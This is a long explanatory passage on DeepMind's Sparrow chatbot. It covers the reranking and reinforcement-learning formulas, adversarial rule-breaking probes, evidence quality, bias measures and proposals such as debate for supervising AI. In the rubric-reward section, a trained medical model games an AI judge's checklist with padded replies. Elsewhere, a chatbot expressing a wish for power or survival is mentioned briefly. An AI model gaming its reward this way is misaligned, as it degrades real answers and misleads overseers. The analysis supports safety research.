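Reranking is the simplest use of these scores. In Sparrow's @8 version, the chatbot writes four replies without evidence. It also writes two search queries, takes two Google results for each, and writes a reply based on each result. The user sees the highest-scoring of the eight replies. This choice also determines whether the user sees evidence, because replies with a clear source tend to score highest on factual questions but not on questions that need no source.

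The score combines preference with rule-following:

$$R_{\text{rerank}} = \frac{e^{R_{pr}}}{e^{R_{pr}} + e^{\text{AVG}(R_{pr})}} \left( \prod_{i=1}^{n} R_{\text{rule}_i} \right)^{1/n}$$

Here *R*<sub>pr</sub> is the reply's preference score, and AVG(*R*<sub>pr</sub>) is the average preference score on a validation set, which is data held back from training. The fraction is the estimated chance that a rater would choose this reply over an average one. *R*<sub>rule<sub>i</sub></sub> is the estimated probability that the reply *follows* rule *i*, so a violation probability of 0.8 becomes a score of 0.2. The number of rules is *n*, and ∏ means that the rule scores are multiplied together. The *n*th root of the product is the scores' geometric mean, which a single low score pulls down further than it would an ordinary average.

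In the example of the user with the bonus, suppose Sparrow had only three rules, the last being the one on financial advice. Reply A names a share to buy. Reply B explains in general terms how people weigh saving against investing. The average preference score is 0.

| | Preference score | Chance of beating an average reply | Rule scores | Geometric mean | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
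| Reply B | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.95, 0.95, 0.9 | 0.93 | 0.58 |

Raters would prefer A, but B scores clearly higher. An ordinary average of A's rule scores would have been 0.67, so the geometric mean penalizes A's one violation more heavily.

The geometric mean penalizes a single likely violation less as the list of rules gets longer. If reply A scores 0.2 on the financial rule and 1 on 22 others, its geometric mean is about 0.93, so the likely violation lowers its score by only 7 percent. A reply that broke no rules would lose just as much if it scored 1 on the financial rule and 0.93 on each of the others because the classifier was slightly less certain about them.

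If a reply breaks one of three rules and scores perfectly on the other two, the penalty cancels out when raters would prefer that reply to one that breaks no rules 78 percent of the time. With 23 rules, 56 percent is enough. A reply that gives financial advice can then beat one that doesn't by being slightly more appealing, even though the classifier has spotted the violation. This follows from the formula and doesn't show how often it happened in practice. A more accurate classifier would only partly make up for the weakness, because it lies in how the formula combines the judgements.

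### Training Sparrow on the scores

To improve the chatbot itself, DeepMind first fine-tuned Chinchilla on replies that raters had preferred and on probing conversations in which the chatbot had behaved well and broken no rule. It then trained the resulting model with reinforcement learning.

At each step, the system takes an unfinished conversation, and Sparrow writes the next message. The reward models score only that message. The conversations came from four sources:

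- questions from the ELI5 set used for GopherCite
- real conversations with people, friendly and adversarial, cut off at a random point
- hostile questions that Chinchilla wrote when prompted to attack a chatbot
- conversations that Sparrow had been having with itself

This last source is *self-play*, in which Sparrow writes the user's messages, the search queries and the chatbot's replies, with a different prompt for each role. If a message is valid and its reward passes a minimum, the system adds it to the conversation and puts the longer conversation back in the pool, up to a limit of 12 messages. Sparrow can therefore train on the later stages of a conversation as well as the opening. The hostile questions matter because a model trained only on polite ones would rarely break a rule, so it would learn little from the rule scores.

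For a chatbot reply, the main part of the reward is

$$R = \frac{R_{pr} - \mu_{pr}}{\sigma_{pr}} + \frac{\bar{R}_{\text{rule}} - \mu_{\text{rule}}}{\sigma_{\text{rule}}}$$

where *R̄*<sub>rule</sub> is the ordinary average of the rule scores. Each μ is a running average of the score beside it, taken over recent replies, and each σ is its standard deviation, a measure of how much the score usually varies. Subtracting one and dividing by the other puts preference and rule-following on the same scale. DeepMind also added simple programmed rewards for valid and concise messages. The user's messages in self-play got no rule score, and rightly so, since a simulated user who never said anything objectionable would be poor practice.

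An ordinary average dilutes a violation even more than a geometric one. With one score of 0.2 and 22 scores of 1, it is 0.965. But dividing by the standard deviation can restore much of the penalty. If the recent average is 0.98 with a standard deviation of 0.01, then 0.965 is one and a half standard deviations below average, enough to cancel the advantage of a reply that raters like one standard deviation more than usual. If recent replies have been worse and more varied, say with an average of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.05, the same reply is slightly above average on rule-following and earns a bonus. The penalty for breaking a rule therefore depends on the average and spread of recent scores, and it should rise as Sparrow gets better at following the rules.

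The algorithm, called advantage actor-critic, trains an extra output to predict Sparrow's reward in a given conversation. Training makes a reply more likely if its reward is above the prediction and less likely if it is below. DeepMind kept GopherCite's penalty for drifting, measured against the unchanged copy of Chinchilla, which it called the teacher.

To see what each part of the training contributed, the team trained versions with some parts left out. Training on preference scores alone made people like the replies much more, but the model broke more rules when people tried to make it do so. Adding either the hostile conversations or the rule scores reduced violations. The version with both broke the fewest rules, and people still preferred it to prompted Chinchilla by a wide margin. This is good evidence that the rule scores helped, since the hostile conversations alone didn't reduce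 violations as much.

### Do specific rules beat "do no harm"?

Writing 23 rules and asking people to make the chatbot break each one is laborious. A simpler alternative is to ask people to make it do something harmful in any way they like, then train a classifier to separate safe conversations from unsafe ones. DeepMind also ran this open-ended version of the probing task to compare the two approaches.

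Specific rules made raters' judgements more consistent. Agreement was 0.53 with specific rules and 0.37 with the general instruction, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Even with the same specific rule, raters often disagreed about the same conversation, which limits how good any classifier trained on their judgements can be.

The classifiers showed a similar gap. The team measured them by AUC, the chance that a classifier gives a randomly chosen bad conversation a worse score than a randomly chosen good one. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

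| Training data | Classifier with specific rules | General safe-or-unsafe classifier |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Half | 0.81 | 0.69 |

The classifier that used specific rules did better with half the data than the general one did with all of it, so a laboratory that pays people for every conversation could spend less on data.

General probing did find harms that none of the specific rules covered, in at least 19 of 566 conversations (about one in thirty). A classifier that only judges whether listed rules were broken cannot flag such harms, however accurate it is. This suggests that a developer needs some open-ended probing to find out what to write rules about, and specific rules to train on what it finds.

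Anthropic soon tested how well a single broad rule would work. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) used a language model instead of human raters to choose the less harmful of two replies. In one experiment, the model's only guidance was a principle amounting to "do what's best for humanity". Crowdworkers judged a chatbot trained on those choices nearly as harmless as one trained with a longer list of principles about harm. The chatbot trained with the single principle was also less likely to express a wish for power or survival.

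This contradicts DeepMind's result less than it seems to. Sparrow's rules helped human raters agree with one another and helped a classifier learn from a small number of their verdicts. Anthropic used no human raters for harmlessness and could generate as many comparisons as it liked. Its broad principle also worked adequately only with a model of 175 billion parameters, two and a half times the size of Chinchilla. Kundu and colleagues found that detailed principles still gave finer control over particular harms. They also noted a serious drawback, that the broad principle leaves the model to decide what is good for humanity. A developer who wants a chatbot to refuse to give share tips can't rely on a general principle for that.

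Narrow questions can help today's models too, at least with images. *Visual Compliance via Executable Safety Rule Entailment* (2026) tested how often a model wrongly flagged pictures unrelated to a given rule. When the model judged each of 16 content rules whole, the overall rate was 12.1 percent, and the rate for the rule on dangerous organisations and individuals was 52.8 percent. Splitting each rule into small factual checks cut the overall rate to 2.0 percent. Results got slightly worse for one rule, on violent and graphic content, though its error rate was already low.

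### From 23 rules to hundreds

Glaese and colleagues doubted whether their approach would scale to hundreds of rules. One obstacle is the amount of data needed. At some 600 conversations per rule, 300 rules would take more than 180,000, though a classifier that reads its rules as text might need fewer examples for each new one. Another obstacle is that each rule counts for less as rules are added. With 200 rules, a score of 0.2 on one of them lowers the geometric mean to only 0.99, so the offending reply would win if raters preferred it just 51 percent of the time.

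Developers now often train models against long checklists, with a language model as the judge, and adding up the results has caused trouble. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), researchers trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, to answer medical questions this way. Its score on the kind of checklist used in training rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria written by doctors, which measure whether the reply gets the main decision right, fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

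The reason was that a reply could make up for failing any item on the checklist by meeting another. A reminder to drink water might earn as much as a correct decision to send the patient to hospital, and it is far easier to produce. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for the case. The researchers recovered about a third of the loss by grouping the same criteria so that a group counted only if the reply met every criterion in it. A fuller version, which also cancelled a group's credit for specified failures, reached 36.8, still well below the untrained model. These scores come from an AI judge applying the doctors' criteria, not from doctors.

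Sparrow was less exposed to this failure because most of its rules are prohibitions, and a reply can't accumulate credit by obeying a rule against threats several times over. In Sparrow, a high preference score is the most likely thing to offset a broken rule.

One remedy is to let a failure on an important rule cancel the whole reward. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), the reward drops to zero if a reply scores below 0.5 on any criterion marked essential, or only partly meets two of them. Under that scheme, the reply that named a share to buy would get no reward, however much raters liked it and however many other rules it followed.

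Vetoes also work poorly with long lists of rules, because classifiers make mistakes. If each rule's classifier wrongly flagged one clean reply in 50, and these mistakes were independent, 23 rules would veto 37 percent of clean replies and 300 rules would veto almost all of them. Averaging has a different problem, since it penalizes real violations too little as the list grows. A developer probably has to reserve the veto for a few rules that it can check reliably.

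Another option is to consult fewer rules each time. Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*, started with a pool of 100 safety rules and trained a model to pick five for each pair of replies, favouring rules that are relevant to the question and on which the two replies differ most. If a reply scores 0.2 on one rule and 1 on the rest, its average is 0.99 over the whole pool but 0.84 over five rules that include the broken one. The 8-billion-parameter reward model they trained this way led a public safety ranking of reward models in January 2025, ahead of much larger ones. The method depends on picking the right five, since breaking a rule that isn't selected doesn't lower a reply's score.

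DeepMind asked about each rule separately when training Sparrow. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) compared this with asking a model for a single verdict on the whole list. The paper tested six recent models on 500 conversations, using 57 rules adapted from OpenAI's published specification for its models. A judge that found a violation when considering any rule alone should also have found one when given the whole list. The separate and whole-list verdicts conflicted in roughly 10 to 30 percent of conversations with two rules, and in 40 to 80 percent with all 57.

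In nearly all the significant differences, judges were more lenient towards a rule when they saw it among the others. In one conversation, a parent asked whether melatonin was safe for a 10-year-old, and the chatbot said it generally was and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when asked only about the rule against giving regulated advice, but found none when shown the whole list. Instructing the judges to go through every rule before giving a verdict helped three of the six models and made two worse.

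Liao and colleagues had no correct answers to compare with, so their results don't establish that the stricter, separate verdicts were more accurate. Some of the largest shifts were on matters of style, such as whether a reply was creative, where a judge that sees only one rule may well be too strict. With 57 separate questions, a few mistaken findings of a violation are also enough to make the two methods disagree. But the results suggest that a developer who wants a rule to hold absolutely should be wary of checking it alongside many others. Sparrow's classifier checked one rule at a time, so the other rules couldn't soften its verdict until DeepMind averaged the scores.

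## How well did Sparrow work?

People preferred Sparrow's replies to those of prompted Chinchilla, the model it was trained from, and found Sparrow much harder to trick into breaking a rule. But training did not improve how well it followed five of the rules, and slightly increased its reliance on stereotypes.

### Helpfulness and resistance

A model that does better on one of DeepMind's two main tests tends to do worse on the other. A chatbot that refused to answer anything would never break a rule but would be useless, while one that went along with every request would eventually say something harmful. Glaese and colleagues therefore plotted the two results against each other for each version of the model.

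To measure helpfulness, DeepMind asked raters to choose between three replies to the same message. One came from the model under test and two came from prompted Chinchilla, one version of which never searched the web while the other had to search before every reply. The team included both baselines because raters shown only two replies might have always picked the one with evidence, or always the one without. Each conversation opened with one of 200 messages. Half were questions from ELI5, the Reddit collection that GopherCite also used, and half came from conversations in which DeepMind had people ask Sparrow factual questions.

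DeepMind tested 18 of Sparrow's 23 rules with adversarial probing, in which participants tried to make the model break a particular rule. The team dropped verdicts of "unsure" and reduced the rest to "broke" or "followed". Participants got Sparrow to break the targeted rule in 8 percent of conversations. DeepMind reported a rate roughly three times as high for the original prompted model.

The best version overall combined reinforcement learning with reranking of eight replies. Reranking made people like every model's replies more, including those from Chinchilla with only a prompt. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning made the model harder to trick.

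The 8 percent rate comes from people who were trying to make Sparrow break a rule, so ordinary users would presumably see far fewer violations. If each attempt had an independent 8 percent chance of success, an attacker who tried nine times would be more likely than not to succeed at least once. The figure is also an average over 18 rules, and Sparrow followed some of them much better than others.

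### Five rules that did not improve

Training did not reduce violations of the rules against stereotypes, medical advice, legal advice, microaggressions and insults. Glaese and colleagues suggest three reasons, though they did not test them separately.

One explanation is that Sparrow often found convincing web pages to support replies that broke a rule. Suppose a user asks whether to stop taking a tablet that makes them dizzy. Sparrow finds a health site, repeats its advice and shows the passage. A rater sees a helpful reply with good evidence, and the preference reward model learns to score such replies highly, even though they break the rule on medical advice. DeepMind also didn't block forums, so Sparrow could find support for stereotypes. Search can't be the whole explanation, because the researchers saw the same problem with financial topics, and the rule on financial advice is not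 among the five.

Another possible reason, and the one that best fits the pattern, is a shortage of data. All five are among the rules for which DeepMind limited data collection to protect raters. Shielding raters more carefully from unpleasant material leaves developers with less data for training a classifier to detect it. Using one classifier for all the rules evidently didn't make up for the shortage.

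The third concerns the people who chose between replies, many of whom had never tried to break a rule or judged whether Sparrow had broken one. They may have picked rule-breaking replies without realising it, in which case the preference reward model was rewarding some of the behaviour that the rule reward model penalised. Giving all raters the tutorial on rules would be a fairly easy way to test this.

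### How good was the evidence?

The table shows how often raters found replies supported and plausible, counting only the points in a conversation where they thought the reply needed outside evidence. The last column is the product of the other two. In the @2 version, the reward models choose between a reply with evidence and one without.

| Version | Supported and plausible, as % of replies that showed evidence | Showed evidence, as % of turns that needed it | Showed evidence that passed, as % of turns that needed it |
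|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, chooses whether to search | 57 | 84 | 48 |
| Prompted Chinchilla, always searches | 61 | 100 | 61 |
| Reinforcement learning @2 | 68 | 87 | 59 |
| Prompted Chinchilla, chooses whether to search | 70 | 70 | 49 |
| Prompted Chinchilla @8 | 71 | 88 | 62 |
| SFT @8 | 76 | 91 | 69 |
| Reinforcement learning @8 (the best version of Sparrow) | 78 | 84 | 66 |

DeepMind announced that Sparrow provides a plausible and supported answer 78 percent of the time "when asked a factual question", but that figure covers only the 220 replies that showed evidence. Sparrow showed none on 16 percent of the turns where raters thought it was needed. With those turns included, Sparrow gave evidence that satisfied the raters about 66 percent of the time, slightly less often than the SFT model with the same reranking.

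Prompted Chinchilla reached 71 percent when the reward models picked the best of eight replies, and further training of the chatbot added only a few points. The 71 percent still depended on the raters' judgements, because the reward models were trained on them.

Sparrow's seven-point lead over that baseline is also less certain than it looks. Glaese and colleagues describe the margins beside these scores as 90 percent confidence intervals, but the margins match a single standard error, which measures how much a result typically varies by chance. A 90 percent interval for Sparrow's 78 percent would run from about 73 to 83. The lead over reranked Chinchilla is a little under two standard errors, so it is probably real. The two-point lead over the reranked SFT model could easily be due to chance.

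Sparrow had no direct training in when to show evidence, but its choices matched the raters' judgment of whether a reply needed evidence on about 90 percent of 631 turns. The test questions were mostly factual, with 100 conversational ones written by Chinchilla, so a system that always showed evidence would also have agreed with the raters most of the time.

On 7 percent of turns, the raters wanted evidence but Sparrow gave none. In about half of these cases, they no longer wanted it after reading the reply. The rest included medical questions that Sparrow had rightly declined to answer, questions for which the search had found only poor sources, and cases where the raters had made a mistake.

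### Sparrow against GopherCite

GopherCite cannot handle follow-up questions, so DeepMind compared the two systems on GopherCite's own task. Raters used GopherCite's rating screen to rate answers to 121 of its ELI5 questions. Sparrow had to search every time and picked the best of four answers, while GopherCite picked the best of 16.

Raters found 54 percent of Sparrow's answers supported and plausible, against 59 percent of GopherCite's. Each figure has a 90 percent confidence interval of more than seven points either way, so there is no clear difference. Raters still preferred Sparrow's answer to GopherCite's 63 percent of the time, with an interval from 56 to 70 percent, so people can prefer one system's answers without finding them better supported. Sparrow's model was a quarter the size of GopherCite's and fast enough to chat in real time.

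GopherCite's 59 percent is eight points below the 67 percent that Menick and colleagues had reported for the best of 16 answers on 121 questions from the same set. Chance or a different group of raters could explain the drop. Small differences between studies of this kind therefore mean little, and Sparrow's 78 percent in conversation doesn't show that it used evidence better than GopherCite.

Sparrow also used shorter evidence than GopherCite, because its input had to hold the whole conversation and a prompt as well. DeepMind gave it the extracts that Google shows in its search results. Each reply could draw on only one extract, and Sparrow often copied its wording.

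### Was Sparrow right, and did people trust it?

DeepMind also made a rough attempt to measure how often Sparrow's replies were true. Participants asked factual questions and follow-ups in 200 conversations, 100 with Sparrow and 100 with a prompted Chinchilla that never searched. They had not read Sparrow's rules and were not trying to make the models break them.

Some of the paper's authors then graded the replies for truth on a five-point scale from "false" to "true". They checked each claim against general knowledge and outside sources, and ignored any evidence Sparrow had shown. They left out replies with nothing to check, such as small talk, and those they were unsure about. The participants had also said how trustworthy they found the AI at the end of each conversation.

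| | Prompted Chinchilla, no search | Sparrow |
|---|---|---|
| Replies graded true or mostly true | 63% | 82% |
| Replies graded true | 44% | 63% |
| Participants who found it trustworthy or very trustworthy | 54% | 69% |
| Participants who found it very trustworthy | 23% | 34% |

Nearly one in five of Sparrow's graded replies was false or mostly false, even though nobody was trying to elicit errors. Glaese and colleagues say that mistakes are not hard to find if one looks for them.

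The 19-point gap in correctness is too large to plausibly be due to sampling error, but the researchers graded their own system and could probably tell which replies were Sparrow's from the evidence attached to them. They published the transcripts and their grades, so others can check the grading. Participants made up their own questions, so one system may have been asked easier ones. The graders also ignored whether a reply answered the question, so a true but unhelpful reply got full marks.

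The choice of baseline matters more because prompted Chinchilla could not search, so much of Sparrow's advantage may have come from Google rather than human feedback. A comparison with the Chinchilla that always searched would have helped separate the two effects. The study is good evidence that a trained chatbot with a search engine makes fewer false claims than a prompted one relying on memory, but it doesn't measure how much the training contributed.

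For the trust ratings, each participant talked to both systems in random order. Every reply took at least six seconds, so that neither system would seem better just because it was faster. The 15-point gap in trust is less certain than the gap in correctness, because it is probably less than two standard errors wide. The margins printed with the trust ratings are probably also standard errors, because 90 percent intervals that narrow would require about 150 or more ratings for each set of 100 conversations.

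Participants also gave one rating for a whole conversation, so we can't tell whether they trusted Sparrow less when it was wrong.

### Harms that no single conversation shows

Sparrow's rules deal with *instance harms*, which a person can recognise from a single example. If Sparrow said that women don't make good scientists, a rater could see that it had broken the rule on stereotypes. *Distributional harms* appear only across many replies. Glaese and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that rarely mentions women when people ask about notable scientists. Each reply might be accurate and polite, so the rule reward model, which evaluates one conversation at a time, would not detect the harm.

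DeepMind looked for such patterns with three existing sets of questions. Two of them, Winogender and Winobias, test how a model interprets pronouns. In "The mechanic phoned the customer because she had finished the repair", "she" is the mechanic, but a model that relies on stereotypes may choose the customer. The third, BBQ, which Google has since also used to test Gemini, describes people from different groups and asks a question about them. Some of its questions are deliberately ambiguous, so the right answer to one like "A pensioner and a student both started a computing course. Who struggled?" is "I don't know."

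The *bias score* compares the number of answers that fit a stereotype with the number that go against it:

$$s = 2 \times \frac{n_{\text{fits}}}{n_{\text{fits}} + n_{\text{against}}} - 1$$

A score of 1 means that every answer fits the stereotype, −1 that every answer goes against it, and 0 that the two are balanced. On Winogender, reinforcement learning raised the bias score from 0.06 to 0.10, or from 53 stereotyped answers in 100 to 55. Prompted Chinchilla already had a much larger bias on the harder Winobias sentences, where it was about 36 percentage points more likely to be right when the right answer fitted the stereotype. The gap was about the same in the trained model.

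For ambiguous BBQ questions, DeepMind used a version of the score that gives credit for declining to guess:

$$s_{\text{ambiguous}} = (1 - \text{accuracy}) \times s$$

Accuracy here is the share of questions to which the model correctly answers that it doesn't know, and *s* is calculated from the other answers. The average score over 11 categories rose from 0.05 to 0.10. The score rose in ten of the categories, with larger increases in some, including physical appearance, disability and age.

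Most of this rise came from Sparrow guessing more often. Its accuracy on the ambiguous questions fell from 87 percent to 65 percent, so it guessed on 35 out of every 100 questions instead of 13. The average scores imply that roughly 9 of the 13 guesses followed the stereotype before training, and about 22 of the 35 did afterwards, so each guess was no more likely to follow the stereotype than before.

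The training probably encouraged this. People comparing two replies tend to prefer one that answers the question, and one of Sparrow's rules required this. GopherCite had also become very unlikely to give an uninformative answer. A rater might well accept one of Sparrow's guesses as a reasonable reply.

Reducing instance harms can make distributional harms worse. Glaese and colleagues cite earlier research in which this happened when developers made models less toxic. Sparrow did poorly on both kinds of harm involving stereotypes, since the rule against stereotypes was also one of the five that did not improve under probing.

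The team also checked whether Sparrow answered factual questions about some groups better than others, using three sets of trivia and search questions sorted by the gender, country or occupation of the people they were about. On the largest set, TriviaQA, giving the model evidence raised its accuracy for every group. Across the three sets, evidence removed some of the links between group and accuracy but introduced others. The test did not measure how useful Sparrow would be to members of these groups, which is harder to assess.

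## In what sense was this work progress on human oversight?

Glaese and colleagues acknowledged that their methods reach only "instance harms detectable by raters without significant help". Yet both teams presented their work as a step towards supervising AI on tasks that people cannot judge alone. Their case for this has four premises:

- Human feedback trains a model well only if the people giving it are well informed.
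- A quote beside an answer lets a rater check it faster and more precisely than a link to a whole page would.
- People judge more sharply when they apply one narrow rule than when they look for harm in general.
- A model that can discuss its behaviour could help people judge things they would get wrong alone.

Few people would dispute that raters need to be well informed, but the other premises need evidence. The last premise, that conversation will become an important means of supervising AI, is the most ambitious. Glaese and colleagues expected this and built a chatbot partly to gain experience and tools for that kind of supervision.

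### Four people judge one reply

Glaese and colleagues printed an edited discussion from their office chat to show why a judgement might need discussion. A user who was trying to trick Sparrow had asked for help finding a boyfriend, then said they wanted someone kind and caring, like Sparrow. Sparrow thanked them, said it couldn't feel love, and added that the user was looking for a man and that it was "clearly not a male".

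One author asked whether this was a good reply. Another objected that Sparrow had assumed the user was a woman. A third replied that Sparrow had assumed only that the user wanted a boyfriend, which the user had said. The second author agreed and now thought the conversation was pretty good. A fourth then noticed that "clearly not a male" doesn't make it clear that Sparrow has no gender, and wondered whether the wording arose because chatbots like Siri tend to be female. Sparrow had probably followed the rule they started with, but it might have broken a different one.

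If the objector had been rating alone, DeepMind would have recorded a violation that hadn't happened. The author who corrected the mistake, also rating alone, would have recorded a clean reply and missed its real weakness, that Sparrow had no need to mention gender at all. They had worked on Sparrow, and paid raters would presumably make such mistakes at least as often.

Glaese and colleagues think a capable enough chatbot could supply such corrections. The example doesn't show this, because people made every correction in it.

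### Debate and amplification

Both papers cite existing proposals for getting this kind of help from AI. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue in front of a human judge. Both systems answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. The judge decides which system said the most true and useful things, and training rewards the winner.

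Suppose two systems are debating where a judge should go on holiday. One says Alaska and the other says Bali, and the judge prefers Bali. The first system points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. The second answers that express passport service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to consider every fact about both places, because each system does best by raising the fact that matters most.

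Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers, to explain what an opponent adds. Let *H* be 1 if the judge accepts an answer to question *q*, and 0 otherwise. GopherCite needs to find some evidence *x* that satisfies the judge:

$$\exists x.\; H(q, x) = 1$$

In a two-turn debate, the evidence must satisfy the judge whatever the opponent says in reply, which is *y*:

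$$\exists x\, \forall y.\; H(q, x, y) = 1$$

The symbol ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". A selective quote can pass the first test but fail the second if the opponent has a good reply to it.

Longer debates can settle harder questions. Suppose a system claims there are 78,500 prime numbers below a million, when there are 78,498. The judge asks how many primes the system counts below 500,000. Since the total is wrong, the claimed count for at least one half must be wrong, and the opponent picks out a half with a wrong count. They split that half in two and repeat the process. After about 20 rounds they are arguing about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

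In theory, if both debaters argue perfectly, a judge who can make only quick checks can settle any problem that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it took. Irving and colleagues call this an analogy, because people are not algorithms. Their proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they say must be tested in each setting.

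The debate experiment involved no people. Two programs took turns revealing pixels from an image of a handwritten digit to the judge, an image classifier that saw only those pixels. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 percent.

The pixels the debaters revealed always came from the real image, and Irving and colleagues stress that debate works only if what the debaters reveal cannot be a lie. GopherCite's constrained sampling provides the same guarantee for quoted text. This guarantee is the best reason to see GopherCite as part of something larger, and Menick and colleagues described answering with evidence as a task that could be embedded in debate.

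The other proposal is *amplification*, described in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018). A person starts with a question too hard to answer directly, such as what the largest risks are in a hundred-page design document. The person breaks it into smaller questions, gives each to a copy of the model, and combines the answers. The model is then trained to give the combined answer by itself. The improved model is a better assistant, so the person can use copies of it to answer harder questions, and the cycle repeats.

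Christiano and colleagues tried this on five artificial problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. The model learned almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to break questions up, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. But a program written for each problem broke up the questions. Christiano and colleagues said the results therefore gave no evidence about whether people could break up real questions.

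### What DeepMind tested in 2022

DeepMind had direct evidence in favor of narrow rules. Raters agreed with each other more about specific rules than about harm in general, and the rules also helped direct their attention. When the team asked people to provoke any kind of harm, few tried to get financial advice, even though the instructions listed every specific harm rule as an example. People assigned that rule succeeded more often.

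Raters can agree and still be wrong. This matters little for a rule like "Do not offer financial advice", because "financial advice" there mostly means whatever careful readers would call financial advice. It matters a great deal for a medical claim, which every rater may misjudge. Narrow rules therefore help people say what they want from a chatbot more than they help people find out whether its answers are correct.

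Glaese and colleagues also doubted that anyone could keep more than a handful of narrow rules in mind, and gave raters at most five at a time. They left open how specific a rule should be.

The case that quotes improved oversight is much weaker. Menick and colleagues argued that quotes reduce raters' effort and make checking faster, but reported no timings. Both teams measured how often raters judged an answer to be supported, not how often the raters were right. A proper test would show the same answers to two groups of raters, one with quotes and one without, and compare how accurately they judged them.

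GopherCite's test on common misconceptions came closest to measuring whether quotes help people spot false answers, but it had no group that judged the claims without a quote or an answer key. Raters approved many false answers, and we can't tell whether the quotes misled them or whether they would have believed even more without the quotes. Sparrow's higher trust ratings don't answer that question either, because people can trust a chatbot more without getting better at spotting its mistakes.

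Glaese and colleagues cited research showing that people hold on to strong beliefs despite compelling evidence against them, and called for more cognitive science on which kinds of evidence work best.

The Sparrow team did not test whether discussion with a model improves supervision. Raters chose between Sparrow's replies and tried to make it break rules, but never asked it to help them judge those replies. Glaese and colleagues described their work as *width*, meaning coverage of many rules and topics. They left *depth*, the careful handling of each case through reasoning and debate, for later work. They called the early evidence on one-step debate mixed. In one study, model-written criticisms helped people notice flaws in summaries, but in another, explanations did not make people's answers more accurate.

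### Does evidence make people better judges?

Google DeepMind later ran the missing comparison. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked crowdworkers whether each of 1,918 sentences from Gemini's replies was accurate. High-quality raters had already labelled the sentences. The team also built an AI fact-checker that searched the web, picked out word-for-word quotes, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. Its confidence was the share of 50 attempts that reached the most common verdict.

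The fact-checker was right 87.7 percent of the time, and unaided individuals were right 75.1 percent of the time. On the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, it was right only 60.5 percent of the time, while a majority vote of raters was right 71.3 percent of the time. The researchers then gave nine groups different parts of the fact-checker's output and compared each group with an unaided group on these sentences.

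Showing raters search results and quotes, without the AI fact-checker's reasoning or verdict, was the only kind of help that made a statistically significant difference to their overall accuracy. These raters were right 73.3 percent of the time, against 69.3 percent for unaided raters, and did about as well as unaided raters even when the AI's hidden verdict was wrong. Raters who also saw the reasoning and verdicts did best when the AI was right, at 86 percent, but significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong.

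These results support showing quotes, but GopherCite used them differently. Jain and colleagues' assistant gathered evidence to check a sentence it had not written. GopherCite chose quotes to support its own answer, so they were more likely to be one-sided. But Jain and colleagues' raters could search the web themselves, while GopherCite's raters were told not to. The quote may have been the only information they had, so a good one could have helped them more.

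The benefit also depended on the raters' experience. When the researchers repeated the study with raters from the same pool, who by then had more practice, unaided accuracy on the full set rose from 75.1 to 82.7 percent. Quotes no longer helped significantly on the hard sentences, and showing the AI's full output with its verdict and confidence made raters less accurate. The study's best result, 91.3 percent, came from using the AI's verdict when it was confident and a majority vote of raters with quotes otherwise. The same method with unaided raters scored 89.3 percent, but practice may explain some of the difference, because the unaided ratings came from the first round and the raters with quotes could have taken part before.

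Other experiments support the claim that short passages save time. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, asked people to check facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals. About 30 percent of these facts were wrong. People who saw the three most relevant paragraphs were about as accurate as people with the whole article, and worked faster. People who saw an AI's explanation were also fast, but accepted more wrong answers. For complicated answers, the whole article may still be better.

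In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had found a similar problem with explanations. Their 80 crowdworkers checked claims faster with an AI's explanation than with a search engine, and about as accurately overall, but relied on the explanation too much when it was wrong. Showing both the explanation and search results was no better than showing search results alone.

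Evidence can help only if people read it. GopherCite's choice to put the quote on the screen looks sensible, because people in an earlier experiment with links clicked on a source only 22 to 28 percent of the time. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), Warren, Shklovski and colleagues showed 208 crowdworkers an AI's verdicts on claims, each with two passages they could open. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that includes the study, 64 percent opened both passages for every claim and only three people opened none. Everyone had access to the passages, so the study does not show how much they improved people's judgement.

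Visible sources can still encourage people to trust an AI too much. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) describes an earlier finding that people who checked an AI's sources became better at telling when to rely on it, but still relied on it too often. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians who worked through written cases with an assistant that cited its sources became more accurate, but also followed some wrong advice. The study had no version without citations, so it can't show whether the citations caused the false reliance.

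### When the AI does part of the judging

Debate and amplification ask an AI to do more than find evidence, and short versions of both have had disappointing results. Jain and colleagues tried a one-round debate that showed raters a case for each verdict. Raters didn't over-rely on it, but their accuracy did not improve. This was a weak test of debate, because the researchers had not trained the AI to argue both sides and the text was twice as long as in any other version. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reported better results with longer debates in which the debaters quoted evidence and the judges could interact with them. Judges with limited access to the source text could work out the truth.

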